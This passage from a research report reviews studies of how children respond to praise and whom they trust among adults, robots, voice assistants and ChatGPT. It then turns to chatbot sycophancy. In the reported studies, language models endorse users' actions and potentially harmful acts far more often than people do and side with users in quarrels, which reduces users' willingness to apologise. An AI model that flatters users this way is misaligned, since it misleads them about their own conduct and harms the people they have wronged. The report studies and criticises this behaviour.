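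4. She then gets a difficult writing task and a difficult puzzle with the chatbot switched off. Researchers record how long she works, whether she comes back after a failure and whether she chooses another hard task.
5. They repeat the last two steps a month later, without any further praise.

Switching the chatbot off matters because its encouragement may keep a child working while it is present but have no lasting effect on her, as may have happened with the robot Tega. The puzzle would show whether praise for writing also affects how children approach a different task. The researchers should include both seven-year-olds and twelve-year-olds, since older children are more likely to take praise for easy work as a sign of low ability.

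To test whether it matters that the praise comes from a machine, researchers could have an adult who has read the story give the same replies to half of each group. They should assign individual children at random within each class, so that no condition is limited to one teacher's class. But classmates will compare replies, and a child who finds that her friend got the same word, "brilliant," may stop believing the praise. This would spoil the comparison, but it is worth recording because it also happens in real classrooms.

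The trial would have to be much larger than any of the robot experiments. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, comparing two equal groups requires about 15.7/d² children per group, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.74, the size Park and colleagues found in persistence, would require about 29 children per group, and they had about 20. Detecting a difference of 0.2, roughly what Bennett-Pierre and colleagues found between process and person praise, would require about 390 per group.

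Testing whether praise works differently from a chatbot than from an adult is harder still. It requires comparing two differences, which takes about four times as many children in total as detecting a single difference of the same size. For an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, that means more than 3,000 children. Collecting several stories from each child and adjusting for earlier scores would reduce the number needed, but a class of 20 with one robot will not be enough.

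Some parents may object to a group that gets constant praise whatever the children write. Many children already get something close to this from commercial chatbots, so a few more weeks of it is a small risk. Still, every child in the trial should finish by meeting a teacher who has read her stories and can tell her honestly which one is best.

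## Whom children believe: accuracy, kindness and machines

If a chatbot tells a girl that her story is finished but her teacher asks for an ending, she has to decide which to believe. When children believe some sources over others, psychologists call it selective trust. Most of their experiments use the names of objects, because even a four-year-old can tell that an adult who calls a ball a shoe is wrong.

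### Two adults and an unfamiliar object

The standard version comes from Koenig and Harris's 2005 paper *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers*, which reported three experiments with 119 children aged three and four.

1. The child watches two adults name some familiar objects. One names them correctly and the other gets them wrong.
2. The child sees an object she doesn't recognise, and the experimenter asks which adult she would like to ask about it.
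3. Each adult gives the object a different invented name, and the experimenter asks the child what she thinks it is called.

Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate adult and tended to accept that adult's name for the new object. Three-year-olds did neither reliably. But when one adult knew the names and the other admitted not knowing them, three-year-olds also preferred the one who knew. They evidently recognised ignorance more easily than error. So if a talking toy always has an answer, a three-year-old never hears the admission of ignorance that would best warn her not to rely on it.

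Children can trust a source that isn't perfect. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which four-year-olds kept learning from a teacher who was only sometimes right. Preschoolers also keep trusting a person who admits not knowing some things but is confident about others.

### A kind person who knows nothing

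Children consider more than accuracy. *When Do Children Trust the Expert?* (Landrum, Mills and Johnston, 2013) tested whether preschoolers would side with someone knowledgeable or someone nice. In the first experiment, two experts disagreed about something that only one of them had studied. Five-year-olds sided with the relevant expert more often than three-year-olds did.

The researchers then described some experts as nice and others as mean. When the relevant expert was mean, children often believed a nice expert in another subject instead. In the last experiment, a mean expert disagreed with a nice person who had no expertise, and preschoolers still accepted the nice person's claims and credited him with knowledge. Throughout, the children found it harder to choose the relevant expert's claim than to say that he was the one who knew, so a child may recognise who knows more and still believe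 somebody else.

The experts in these experiments were mean, so the children may have been avoiding an unpleasant man more than following a pleasant one. They might still trust a friendly source that tells them they are wrong. A girl with a chatbot and a teacher will usually be choosing between two friendly sources, one of which is more candid. The preference for kindness over knowledge may also fade with age. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) summarises three meta-analyses by Tong, Wang and Danovitch, published in 2020, as showing that children prioritise knowledge over social qualities more as they get older.

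### Doubting a compliment

A flatterer is kind but inaccurate. In *Selective Skepticism* (2013), Heyman, Fu and Lee asked 334 children aged seven and ten in the United States and China how far to believe praise and criticism of another pupil's schoolwork. As the title suggests, the children did not find every evaluation equally credible. So primary-school children can doubt an evaluation of someone's work, as some preschoolers can when they see a teacher praise good and bad tracings alike.

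However, the children in the study didn't know the pupil being praised, so they had no personal reason to want the compliment to be true. A child who is told that her own story is wonderful does. If the compliment comes from a chatbot, she also has less evidence about why it was made. She may know that her grandmother praises her out of love, and that a shop assistant who admires her shoes wants to sell her another pair. A chatbot has neither motive, so a ten-year-old could reasonably but wrongly conclude that its praise must be impartial. To see why it isn't, she would have to know something about how companies train chatbots. It is a guess that children reason this way, since Heyman and colleagues asked about evaluations from people.

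### Robots that get names wrong

Researchers have repeated the naming experiment with machines. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. Each child watched an adult or a small humanoid robot called NAO name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly. The same adult or robot then named unfamiliar objects, and the researchers recorded whether the child accepted the names.

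The adult copied the robot's movements so the two behaved alike, according to Neuroscience News' *Kids’ Trust in Robots vs Humans*. An experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions, so the child would feel less pressure to agree with whoever was giving the names.

Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. When the robot and the adult made mistakes, older children distrusted them about equally, but younger children trusted the robot less than the adult.

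Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found much the same with 180 Chinese preschoolers whose average age was just over four. They added a voice assistant, so each child dealt with an assistant, a robot or a person. Children accepted new words from assistants and robots that had been right before and tended to reject new words from those that had been wrong. They generally trusted people, even those who had just made mistakes.

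Young preschoolers may therefore hold machines to a stricter standard than people, perhaps because they have learned that an adult who calls a ball a shoe is usually playing, whereas a machine that does so is broken. Neither study tested that explanation. If they do hold machines to a stricter standard, a toy that got simple words wrong would soon lose a three-year-old's trust. But modern chatbots rarely make such mistakes, so this kind of caution gives her little protection.

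*When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), by Stower, Kappas and Sommer, seems to show the opposite. In the study, children aged three to six chose between a robot and a person. When both had been reliable, the children picked the robot more often, according to PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*. The youngest preferred the robot most strongly, while older children leaned more towards the person, especially if the person had been reliable. Children also tended to prefer the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell secrets to.

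The findings may conflict because the methods differed. In the Singapore study, each child had only one source and could accept or reject what it said. The children in the study by Stower and colleagues had two sources. When both had been right, the children had no reason to doubt either and could pick the one they liked more. A three-year-old could therefore be quick to distrust a robot that makes mistakes and still prefer it to an equally accurate adult.

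### A partner who starts making mistakes

Children will usually see a chatbot get things right for a while before it makes an error. Flanagan and colleagues tested this situation with 168 American children aged four to seven. Each child played a guessing game over Zoom with a video of either a NAO robot or a woman called Anne. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three invented names for a strange object. The child then chose a name, and a bell or a buzzer showed whether the choice was right.

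Each partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some added "I am so sorry", and others said "ha ha I told you the wrong one".

| What the partner had done so far | Children who took its next suggestion |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 61% with Anne, 62% with the robot |
| Four right answers, one wrong | 57–68%, depending on the group |
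| Four right answers, two wrong | 25–43%, but 7% if Anne had boasted of misleading them |
| Four right answers, three wrong | 18–25%, but 11% if Anne had boasted of misleading them |

A child who guessed at random would have agreed with the partner a third of the time. Most children therefore still trusted the partner after one mistake, but after two its suggestions had little influence, despite its four earlier successes. Overall, children trusted Anne and the robot about equally.

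Older children were less trusting than younger ones from the start, and a single mistake without an apology lowered their trust more. They were also less trusting than 168 adults who played the same game. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who have started school take a word game more seriously because adults now judge them on what they learn. Children who use a robot mainly for fun have less reason to care whether it is right.

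An apology changed this in one case. When a robot and a woman apologised in the same words, older children trusted the robot more. Flanagan and colleagues think children may hear a person's apology as mere good manners but take a robot's as sincere, because they don't expect one from a machine. If so, chatbots gain trust they haven't earned, since they apologise readily and an apology doesn't mean the next answer will be better. But the result comes from an exploratory analysis, and each group had only 28 children, including the younger ones. The odds of trusting the apologetic robot were 3.3 times those of trusting the apologetic woman (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 10.2), so the true difference could be very small.

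The researchers also asked the children what they thought the robot could do. Those who believed it knew the answers to many questions trusted it more. Believing that it could think, or could tell good from bad, made no difference to their trust. So a machine may not need to seem human for a child to believe it. This fits an earlier finding, described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), that children evaluating assistants such as Alexa mostly mention competence and predictability.

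### Facts from a device, friends from a person

Whom school-age children believe depends a good deal on the kind of question. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) ran two studies, each with 40 children aged four or five and 40 aged seven or eight. In one, the children heard a voice assistant and a woman answer the same kinds of questions and decided whom to believe. In the other, they chose whether to ask the assistant or the woman.

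In both studies, older children relied more on the assistant for facts and more on the woman for personal information. In the study of belief, the personal information was about an experimenter who was the woman's friend. This division is sensible, since a friend is likely to know things about the experimenter that a device does not. The children's trust also predicted what they later remembered, so whom children believe may influence what they learn.

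Children's preference for facts from a device extends beyond voice assistants. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report that by age seven, children often prefer technology to teachers, other adults and friends for science facts and current events. They even prefer it for predictions about the future, which neither a teacher nor a device can know.

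Children may prefer to ask a device without being more likely to believe it. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* describes a study in which about 30 children aged five and six could ask either an Amazon Echo or a person about obscure animals. They asked the Echo more often but were not significantly more inclined to accept its answers. With so few children, the study could easily have missed a difference in belief, but the children may also have chosen the Echo more often because asking a talking device is fun.

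These findings are easier to reconcile if children learn two things at different ages. Preschoolers mostly learn to trust a source less after it makes mistakes, and for a time they excuse people more readily than machines. By seven or eight, children also have a general idea of what each kind of source is good for, so they can trust a new assistant on facts before it has answered anything. In the naming experiments, children's trust in the robot depended more on how it had just named a few objects. Experience with machines could matter too. Li and Yow tested children in 2017 and 2018, years before ChatGPT, and a five-year-old today may expect more from a machine that talks.

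### A parent or ChatGPT

The experiment closest to a child's situation at home comes from Uppsala University in Sweden. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck, Katja Kallin and Adam Ström published it in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. SmarterArticles' blog post *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes in detail how they had 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds choose between ChatGPT's voice mode and their own mother or father.

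1. The child chatted freely with ChatGPT for about five minutes. The researchers had told it the child's name and interests. A short demonstration of its abilities followed.
2. The parent waited in a nearby room, where the child could reach them by smartphone. ChatGPT was on an iPad, so both sources were only voices.
3. The child heard 21 questions, seven of each kind, and chose who should answer each one. Only the chosen source replied.
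4. The researchers muted the microphones between turns, so neither source knew when the child had passed it over.

The researchers told ChatGPT to answer in a way that suited a child of that age and to ask no follow-up questions. The parents answered as they normally would. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that children would choose ChatGPT for facts and their parents for personal questions. They made no prediction about questions that involved working out what other people think or feel, because they could see reasons for either choice.

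Scores ran from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to 7, for one who always chose ChatGPT. The percentages below are converted from these scores, assuming each choice counted for one point.

| Kind of question | Age six: score | Age six: chose ChatGPT | Age eight: score | Age eight: chose ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as the distance to the Moon | 2.23 | 66% | 2.09 | 65% |
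| Other people, such as why someone keeps looking at you | 2.74 | 70% | 2.83 | 70% |
| The child's own life, such as her first word | −2.60 | 31% | −4.26 | 20% |

The children chose ChatGPT slightly more often for questions about other people than for factual questions, though chance could explain the difference. They did not seem to think a question about a silent stare was better suited to a parent than one about the distance to the Moon. Unlike the Moon's distance, which has one right answer, a stare can mean many things, and a parent may know that the classmate who keeps staring quarrelled with the child last week. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that children who regularly take such questions to AI might also learn from it how to describe and explain what people feel.

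These preferences were fairly moderate. The children still chose their parents for about a third of the questions about facts and other people. Novelty probably explains some of ChatGPT's popularity, since children can talk to their parents any evening. But it can't explain all of it, because a child who only wanted to play with the iPad would have used it for personal questions too. One child gave a good reason for taking those to a parent: "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

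Most of the 70 children (82%) said that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Among the eight-year-olds the figure was 94%, which implies about 70% among the six-year-olds. One six-year-old said, "Everyone can make mistakes." Another said that it had just lied, which treats an error as intentional. When the researchers asked who knew the most about things, 51% of the children named the AI, 23% their parents and 26% both equally. Only one eight-year-old named a parent.

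Astor and colleagues call it a "developmental paradox" that older children trusted the AI more relative to their parents while being more aware of its mistakes. The table gives only limited support for this. Eight-year-olds were no more likely than six-year-olds to choose ChatGPT for facts, and they chose it less often for personal questions. The greater trust appears mainly in their answers about who knows most. The combination is also not very paradoxical, because an eight-year-old can know that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong about planets and still reasonably expect her father to be wrong more often.

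Astor and colleagues acknowledge several limits.

- They tested one AI system, in one Swedish university city, with families from fairly similar backgrounds.
- They tested the two age groups at different times in 2025, so some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with age.
- The children had time to get used to ChatGPT at the start, but no matching session with their parents.
- Nobody asked the children why they chose as they did. They may have thought ChatGPT more knowledgeable, less likely to judge them or simply more interesting.

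The experiment also measured whom children asked, but not whether they believed the replies. Each child heard an answer only from the source she chose, so she never had to decide between her mother's answer and a different one from ChatGPT.

Children who know that a chatbot can be wrong may still not be careful with what it tells them. *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots*, from the online safety organisation Internet Matters, describes a survey of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17. It reports that two in five of those who used chatbots had no concerns about following their advice, rising to half among vulnerable children.

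A question like "Is my story good?" does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. The girl might take it to her mother, who knows her, because it is about something she made. She might also take it to ChatGPT, because answering it seems to require knowing a lot about stories. Like the question about the stare, it has no single right answer. The Uppsala results show that children may still ask a machine questions of that kind, but they don't show whom a child would ask about her own work.

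### When agreement looks like accuracy

Nearly all of these experiments vary whether a source is accurate, but hardly any vary whether it agrees with the child. Agreeing too readily is a more typical fault in a chatbot than misnaming a familiar object. A child can easily confuse agreement with accuracy, because she can only check a source against what she already believes.

Suppose a girl has an opinion on 100 questions and is right about 80 of them. She asks two chatbots about all 100. One always agrees with her, and the other gives the correct answer every time, so it corrects her when she is wrong.

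| | Right answers | Answers that seem right to her |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that always agrees | 80 | 100 |
| Chatbot that knows every answer | 100 | 80 |

If she trusts the source that seems right more often, she will choose the worse one. This problem didn't arise in the naming experiments, because the children already knew what a ball is called. In the game with Anne and the robot, the children didn't know the names, but a buzzer exposed every mistake.

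The example exaggerates the danger for facts. Children know that there is a lot they don't know, and a girl who is unsure whether a whale is a fish may welcome a correction. She may also find out at school which chatbot was right. But nothing alerts her if she wrongly thinks her own dragon story is finished. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* describes earlier work in which children's trust in voice assistants changed most when they learned about the assistants' sources of information. A chatbot can name a source for the distance to the Moon, but sources don't help much with her story because she can't look up whether it is good.

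Adults tend to trust sycophantic chatbots more, but it is not clear whether children do too. ADM+S Centre's *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics* (2026) describes an Australian project that helps young children think about ethical problems with voice chatbots, and its pilot phase focused on sycophancy. Because the project draws children's attention to flattery in order to teach them about it, it can't show whether they would have noticed it on their own.

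A small change to the standard experiment would test that. Two voice assistants could name familiar objects equally well, but one would accept the child's wrong guesses about unfamiliar animals and the other would gently correct them. The experimenter would then ask the child which assistant she wanted to ask about a new animal and which she wanted to show her drawing.

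## Chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel

Children ask chatbots about their quarrels as well as their stories, and a chatbot that agrees too readily about a quarrel can harm the other person too. Wrongly telling a girl that her dragon story is finished affects only her, but if the chatbot wrongly tells her that she was right to shout at a friend, the friend may never get an apology, and the girl may not learn how her shouting affected her friend.

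### How children learn that they have hurt someone

A toddler who runs into a chair feels pain and is more careful next time, but hitting another child doesn't hurt her, so she depends on other people's reactions to learn that it is wrong. *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, a study of children aged 14 to 24 months, gives this as one reason for mothers to be especially firm in forbidding it. Older children can hurt someone without seeing the result. A boy who leaves a friend out of a game may be at the other end of the playground when the friend starts to cry.

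An adult who saw the friend crying can tell the boy how his actions affected his friend. Psychologists call this induction. *A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* contrasts it with love withdrawal and power assertion. When a girl snatches a toy from her brother, her father uses induction if he says, "He's crying because he was still playing with it." He withdraws love if he says he doesn't want to talk to a girl who snatches, and he asserts power if he orders her to her room. The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought induction worked best because it leads the child to feel guilt out of empathy for the person she hurt.

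Most of the evidence for this is correlational. According to *Themes and Theories Revisited*, a review of research on families and friendships, early studies found that children whose parents reasoned with them were more considerate, while children whose parents used commands and force were more aggressive and domineering. *Parental discipline, child inhibitory control and prosocial behaviors* (Yavuz, Dys and Malti, 2022) reported that parents' discipline was linked to children's kindness indirectly, through the children's sympathy. But parents may also find it easier to reason with a child who is already gentle.

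Children also correct each other. According to *Origin and Development of Moral Sense*, they discuss moral problems more freely with other children than with adults because they are equals. A friend can say "You always pick the teams" and refuse to play. Often nobody is simply in the wrong. In *Talking About Right and Wrong*, Wainryb and Recchia point out that everyday conflicts can involve needs that cannot all be met, so someone gets hurt whatever the child does.

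In *Two for flinching*, Recchia, Wainryb and Pasupathi asked 101 children and adolescents aged 7, 11 and 16 about a time they had hurt a friend and a time they had hurt a younger sibling. The participants described hurting friends as unusual and hard to foresee, and hurting siblings as typical, angry and provoked. A child who didn't foresee the harm may need to be told about it, while one who says "he started it" probably knows that her brother is upset and may need to hear that she overreacted. A chatbot has to judge which kind of help a child needs from her account alone.

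### An uninvited friend

In a hypothetical case, a twelve-year-old boy has four close friends, and his mother lets him invite three of them to a sleepover. The fourth, Sam, finds out at school on Monday. That evening the boy asks a chatbot, "I could only have three people over. Sam found out at school and now he won't talk to me. Was that fair?"

| Possible reply | What the boy learns about Sam |
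|---|---|
| "You had to follow your mum's rule, and it was your party. You did nothing wrong." | Nothing |
| "No, that was unfair. You should have invited him." | That Sam has a reason to complain |
| "You couldn't invite everyone. But Sam was the only one of your friends who wasn't there, and he didn't hear it from you. How might that have felt?" | What the weekend was like for Sam |

The first reply may be correct, since one of the four had to miss out. But the boy could have made a fair choice and still hurt Sam. If the chatbot tells him only that he did nothing wrong, he may conclude that Sam is being unreasonable and wait for Sam to get over it. In the third reply, the chatbot accepts that he had to choose but also gives him a reason to explain himself to Sam, or to invite him over next weekend.

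The second reply is too confident, because the chatbot knows only what the boy has typed. Perhaps Sam had been teasing another guest, or had left the boy out of his own party in March. The boy's mother may know what happened then, and Sam certainly does. *Rethinking Young Children's Social Information Processing*, a theoretical paper, warns that AI assistants tend to validate users and can sound confident when they know very little.

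The chatbot could begin any of these replies by saying that it's horrible when a friend stops talking to you. That would recognise the boy's feelings without deciding who was right.

### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 language models on three sets of messages (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026).

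- The first set had 3,027 requests for personal advice. Advice columnists or Reddit users had already answered them.
- Another had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose authors, according to the forum, were.
- The last had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent some documents.

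The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit quarrels. They endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts, counting only replies that took a clear position.

The best-known figure from the study is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is easy to misread, because the gap is in percentage points. When people took a clear position on a request for advice, they endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. If the models had done so 49% more often, their rate would have been 58%. But Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the preprint of the same paper, list rates from 77% to 94%, with an average of 87%. The models were therefore more than twice as likely as people to endorse the action. (The gap is 48 points by this calculation, and the *Science* article gives both 48 and 49.)

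These rates leave out the many answers that took no clear position. The preprint's counts make it possible to put them back.

| Answers to requests for personal advice | People | The 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly endorsed the action | 12% | 11–40% |
| Clearly rejected it | 19% | 2–7% |
| Did neither | 68% | 57–86% |

Counted this way, two of the smaller models endorsed people's actions about as often as humans did, but every model rejected those actions much less often than humans did. A child who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may therefore get a noncommittal answer more often than open approval, but is unlikely to hear that she behaved badly.

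The human answers are an imperfect standard, because columnists and popular Reddit users may be blunter than a friend or parent would be, and a blunt answer isn't always right. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, though Pulipaka and colleagues found in their September 2026 tests that newer ones still often favour the user unfairly.

### Adults who discussed their quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults, whose average age was 38. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a single reply saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. One quarrel came from a 15-year-old girl who had told her mother at a family birthday dinner that her aunt had really raised her.

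In the remaining experiment, each participant recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases. Some participants discussed leaving someone out, such as by not inviting a sibling to a small party.

Afterwards, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how the ratings differed between those who got agreement and those who got disapproval.

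| | Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | Imagined quarrel, varying its supposed author | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, probably because people already had opinions about them, but a change of half a point after one short chat is still noticeable. When participants wrote to the other person in their quarrel, 75% of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed with them.

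One possible reason is that the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies during the live chats, much less often than the disapproving one. In that respect, the agreeable chatbot did the opposite of a parent who uses induction.

People also trusted the agreeable chatbot more. After the live chat, those who had talked with it rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher than others rated the disapproving one, and they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In the preprint, 7% of people who had talked with the agreeable chatbot described it as objective or unbiased without being asked, about the same as the 8% for the disapproving one.

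The advice swayed participants even when they knew it came from an AI. They trusted a reply more when told that it came from a person, but it had no greater effect on their view of the quarrel. A friendly tone made no difference to their view either. If children respond as adults do, a toy that reminds them it is only a robot could still persuade them that they were right.

The experiments compared a chatbot that always told people they were right with one that always told them they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues explain that they didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference between the two chatbots' effects may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. For the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about quarrels in which either side might have had a point, so being more willing to apologise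 was not always the better outcome. The results show that a chatbot's verdict can sway people, but because neither chatbot's judgement depended on what the person had done, they don't show how people would respond to one that criticised them only when they deserved it.

### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. They ran five main studies with 3,075 American adults.

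In one of these, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots and then thought about discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked with the agreeable chatbot expected it to take slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

The longest study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had no chatbot, and the others had up to 12 conversations about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, with a chatbot that was agreeable, neutral or challenging. Compared with the neutral group, the agreeable group moved 0.37 points closer, on a 7-point scale, to preferring the chatbot's advice over that of friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51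 versus 5.70 out of 7).

These differences are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues planned the comparison of social satisfaction only as an exploratory one. The agreeable group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by them. The difference in satisfaction seemed to depend on how closely the chatbot's understanding matched that of friends and family. This suggests that people began to compare the chatbot with friends and family, and that friends, who sometimes disagree or need things explained, seemed slightly worse by comparison.

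Another experiment, with 1,099 people, makes the findings of Cheng and colleagues less certain. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked with the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had talked with the neutral one, and they were just as able to see that person's side. This doesn't contradict the *Science* paper, which measured people's views of their own conduct, but it is a reason to suspect that the paper would have found smaller effects if it had compared agreeable chatbots with a neutral one.

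Many people still choose a chatbot that agrees with them when they can. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% preferred to keep talking to the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say its advice was the most useful.

### An argument about social learning

Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, argue that approval from chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel could leave young people with weaker social skills. They report no original data, and some of their four premises have more support than others.

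1. People learn social skills from responses that vary with what they do. A teenager's joke gets a laugh or a silence, and she adjusts the next one. This is the best-supported premise, because a long tradition of research on learning shows that consequences shape behaviour. But children also learn from explanations and by watching others, so they don't need a reaction to everything they do.
2. A chatbot's approval varies little with the user's behaviour, because its training rewards agreeable replies. This is partly true. When they took a clear position, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed 87% of actions in ordinary requests for advice and 47% of potentially harmful ones. The two sets of messages differ in other ways too, but the models were evidently not blind to what people had done. They were just much too lenient.
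3. Someone who gets approval whatever she does cannot tell which behaviour works. She may not find out that her apology sounded defensive, or that another one was good. This follows if the chatbot is her only source of feedback, but it is much less clear if she also sees how her friend reacts.
4. Adolescents are especially exposed, because they are still learning to handle conflict, rejection and closeness. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that agreeable chatbots affect adolescents more than adults.

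Compton and Nagendran say that validation is often the right response, but they worry about a chatbot that can't respond in any other way. Such a chatbot may also fail to react to how children treat it. If a boy tells it, "You didn't do a good job on that," it may apologise and thank him, whereas a classmate would probably ask what was wrong with the work or take offence. He could learn from the classmate that vague criticism is annoying and hard to act on.

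*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) illustrates the worry with a computer simulation of 20 pupils who quarrelled, made up and sometimes consulted a chatbot. In all ten versions of the classroom, pupils with an affirming chatbot ended up less self-reliant than pupils without AI. But the program raised a pupil's self-reliance whenever the pupil shared a worry with a friend or kept it private, so the result follows partly from the program's rules. Tamai and Dan say that their numbers do not measure effects on people.

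### Whether children would respond in the same way

Children get much correction that adults don't. The boy will see Sam at school the next day, and his mother may ask why Sam no longer comes round. An adult who has offended a cousin can avoid her for months. Most teenagers also don't rely on chatbots for this kind of help. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a survey in which 12% of American teenagers turned to chatbots for personal support. For most children, then, a chatbot's opinion of a quarrel is one of several they hear.

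Which of those opinions a child hears first could still matter. If the boy asks the chatbot first and feels he has talked about the quarrel enough, as the adults tended to, he may not mention Sam to his mother. Younger children may also readily take such questions to a chatbot. In the Uppsala experiment, six- and eight-year-olds chose ChatGPT over a parent for about 70% of questions about other people.

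It is also unclear whether children would be easier to sway than adults. A twelve-year-old has had fewer quarrels to learn from and may know less about how chatbots work. But he may care more about keeping a friend he sees every day, and so be less willing to accept that he has nothing to apologise for.

Some children need someone on their side. A girl whose classmates bully her may ask a chatbot whether she was mean to stop sitting with them. The chatbot should tell her she wasn't, and one that always asked how the other children felt could make her feel worse. An anxious child who apologises for everything might also benefit from hearing that she did nothing wrong.

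In *I am here for you*, the closest study of this kind of support among adolescents, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 to read two conversations between a chatbot and a student whose project group had ignored the student's ideas. One chatbot said it cared, hated what had happened and would always be there to listen. The other said that AI has no feelings, and suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas without meaning to. Both encouraged the student to talk to the group.

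| Average rating, out of 5 | Caring chatbot | Matter-of-fact chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

More of the adolescents preferred the caring chatbot, while their parents were more likely than they were to prefer the matter-of-fact one. Kim and colleagues say the adolescents found the two similarly helpful, although the average ratings differed more for helpfulness than for trust. The researchers meant to vary only the style of conversation, but only the matter-of-fact chatbot offered an innocent explanation for what the group had done. The results therefore don't show whether the adolescents liked the caring chatbot for its warmth or for taking the student's side.

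The adolescents only read about a student whom others had treated badly. Nobody asked them how they would respond to a chatbot that excused their own unkindness. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an agreeable chatbot makes children less willing to apologise.

Kim and colleagues also found that adolescents who preferred the caring chatbot had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the others. In the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, adults with weaker social ties were no more affected by agreement than other adults. But a lonely twelve-year-old may have nobody else to ask about Sam, so he would need the chatbot's comfort more and be less likely to hear a different opinion.

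## How a children's chatbot should give feedback, and what the rules require

A lonely child may need both comfort and an honest opinion from a chatbot, sometimes in the same reply. The research on praise suggests six rules for giving both. Before releasing a chatbot, a developer could test each rule on real sums, stories and poems by children of different ages.

| Rule | Test | Support |
|---|---|---|
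| Name something specific and true | Teachers can find what the reply describes in the child's work | Modest |
| Praise the work or the strategy, never a trait | No reply credits a success to being clever or talented | Moderate, for a small effect |
| Keep praise in proportion | Teachers who see only the replies can tell which went with the better work | Strong for what praise can teach, mixed for motivation |
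| Say what is wrong and what to try next | Every reply to a wrong answer makes the mistake clear and offers a next step | Moderate |
| Stay warm to the child | With the verdicts blanked out, readers can't tell which replies went with poor work | Moderate for people, untested for chatbots |
| Do not praise every turn | Some replies only ask, answer or explain | Weak, and may not apply to toddlers |

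These ratings come from studies of people and a few robots, since nobody appears to have tested the rules on children who use chatbots. More experiments support the rule about traits than any other, although later studies found much smaller effects than the 1998 ones. The evidence for praising strategy rather than a good result is weaker.

Praise should be in proportion to the work, partly because no child can learn anything about her work from praise she would have received anyway. The claim that inflated praise also discourages insecure children from trying hard tasks rests mainly on one museum experiment, and a second experiment found no reliable effect of such praise.

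The evidence for correcting children's mistakes comes largely from the study of a smart speaker that read a story about three bears, but nobody tested the speaker's explanations separately from its questions. Five-year-olds also learned as many English words from a robot that never commented on their answers as from one that did. The stronger argument for correcting them is that a child who believes a wrong answer is right has no reason to change it.

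The last rule has the least support. Seven-year-olds in one Israeli experiment learned less from the word "good" after an adult had repeated it for no reason. But toddlers kept trying slightly longer when a robot or an adult praised them every ten seconds, so a toy for two-year-olds may not need to limit its praise.

### A wrong sum

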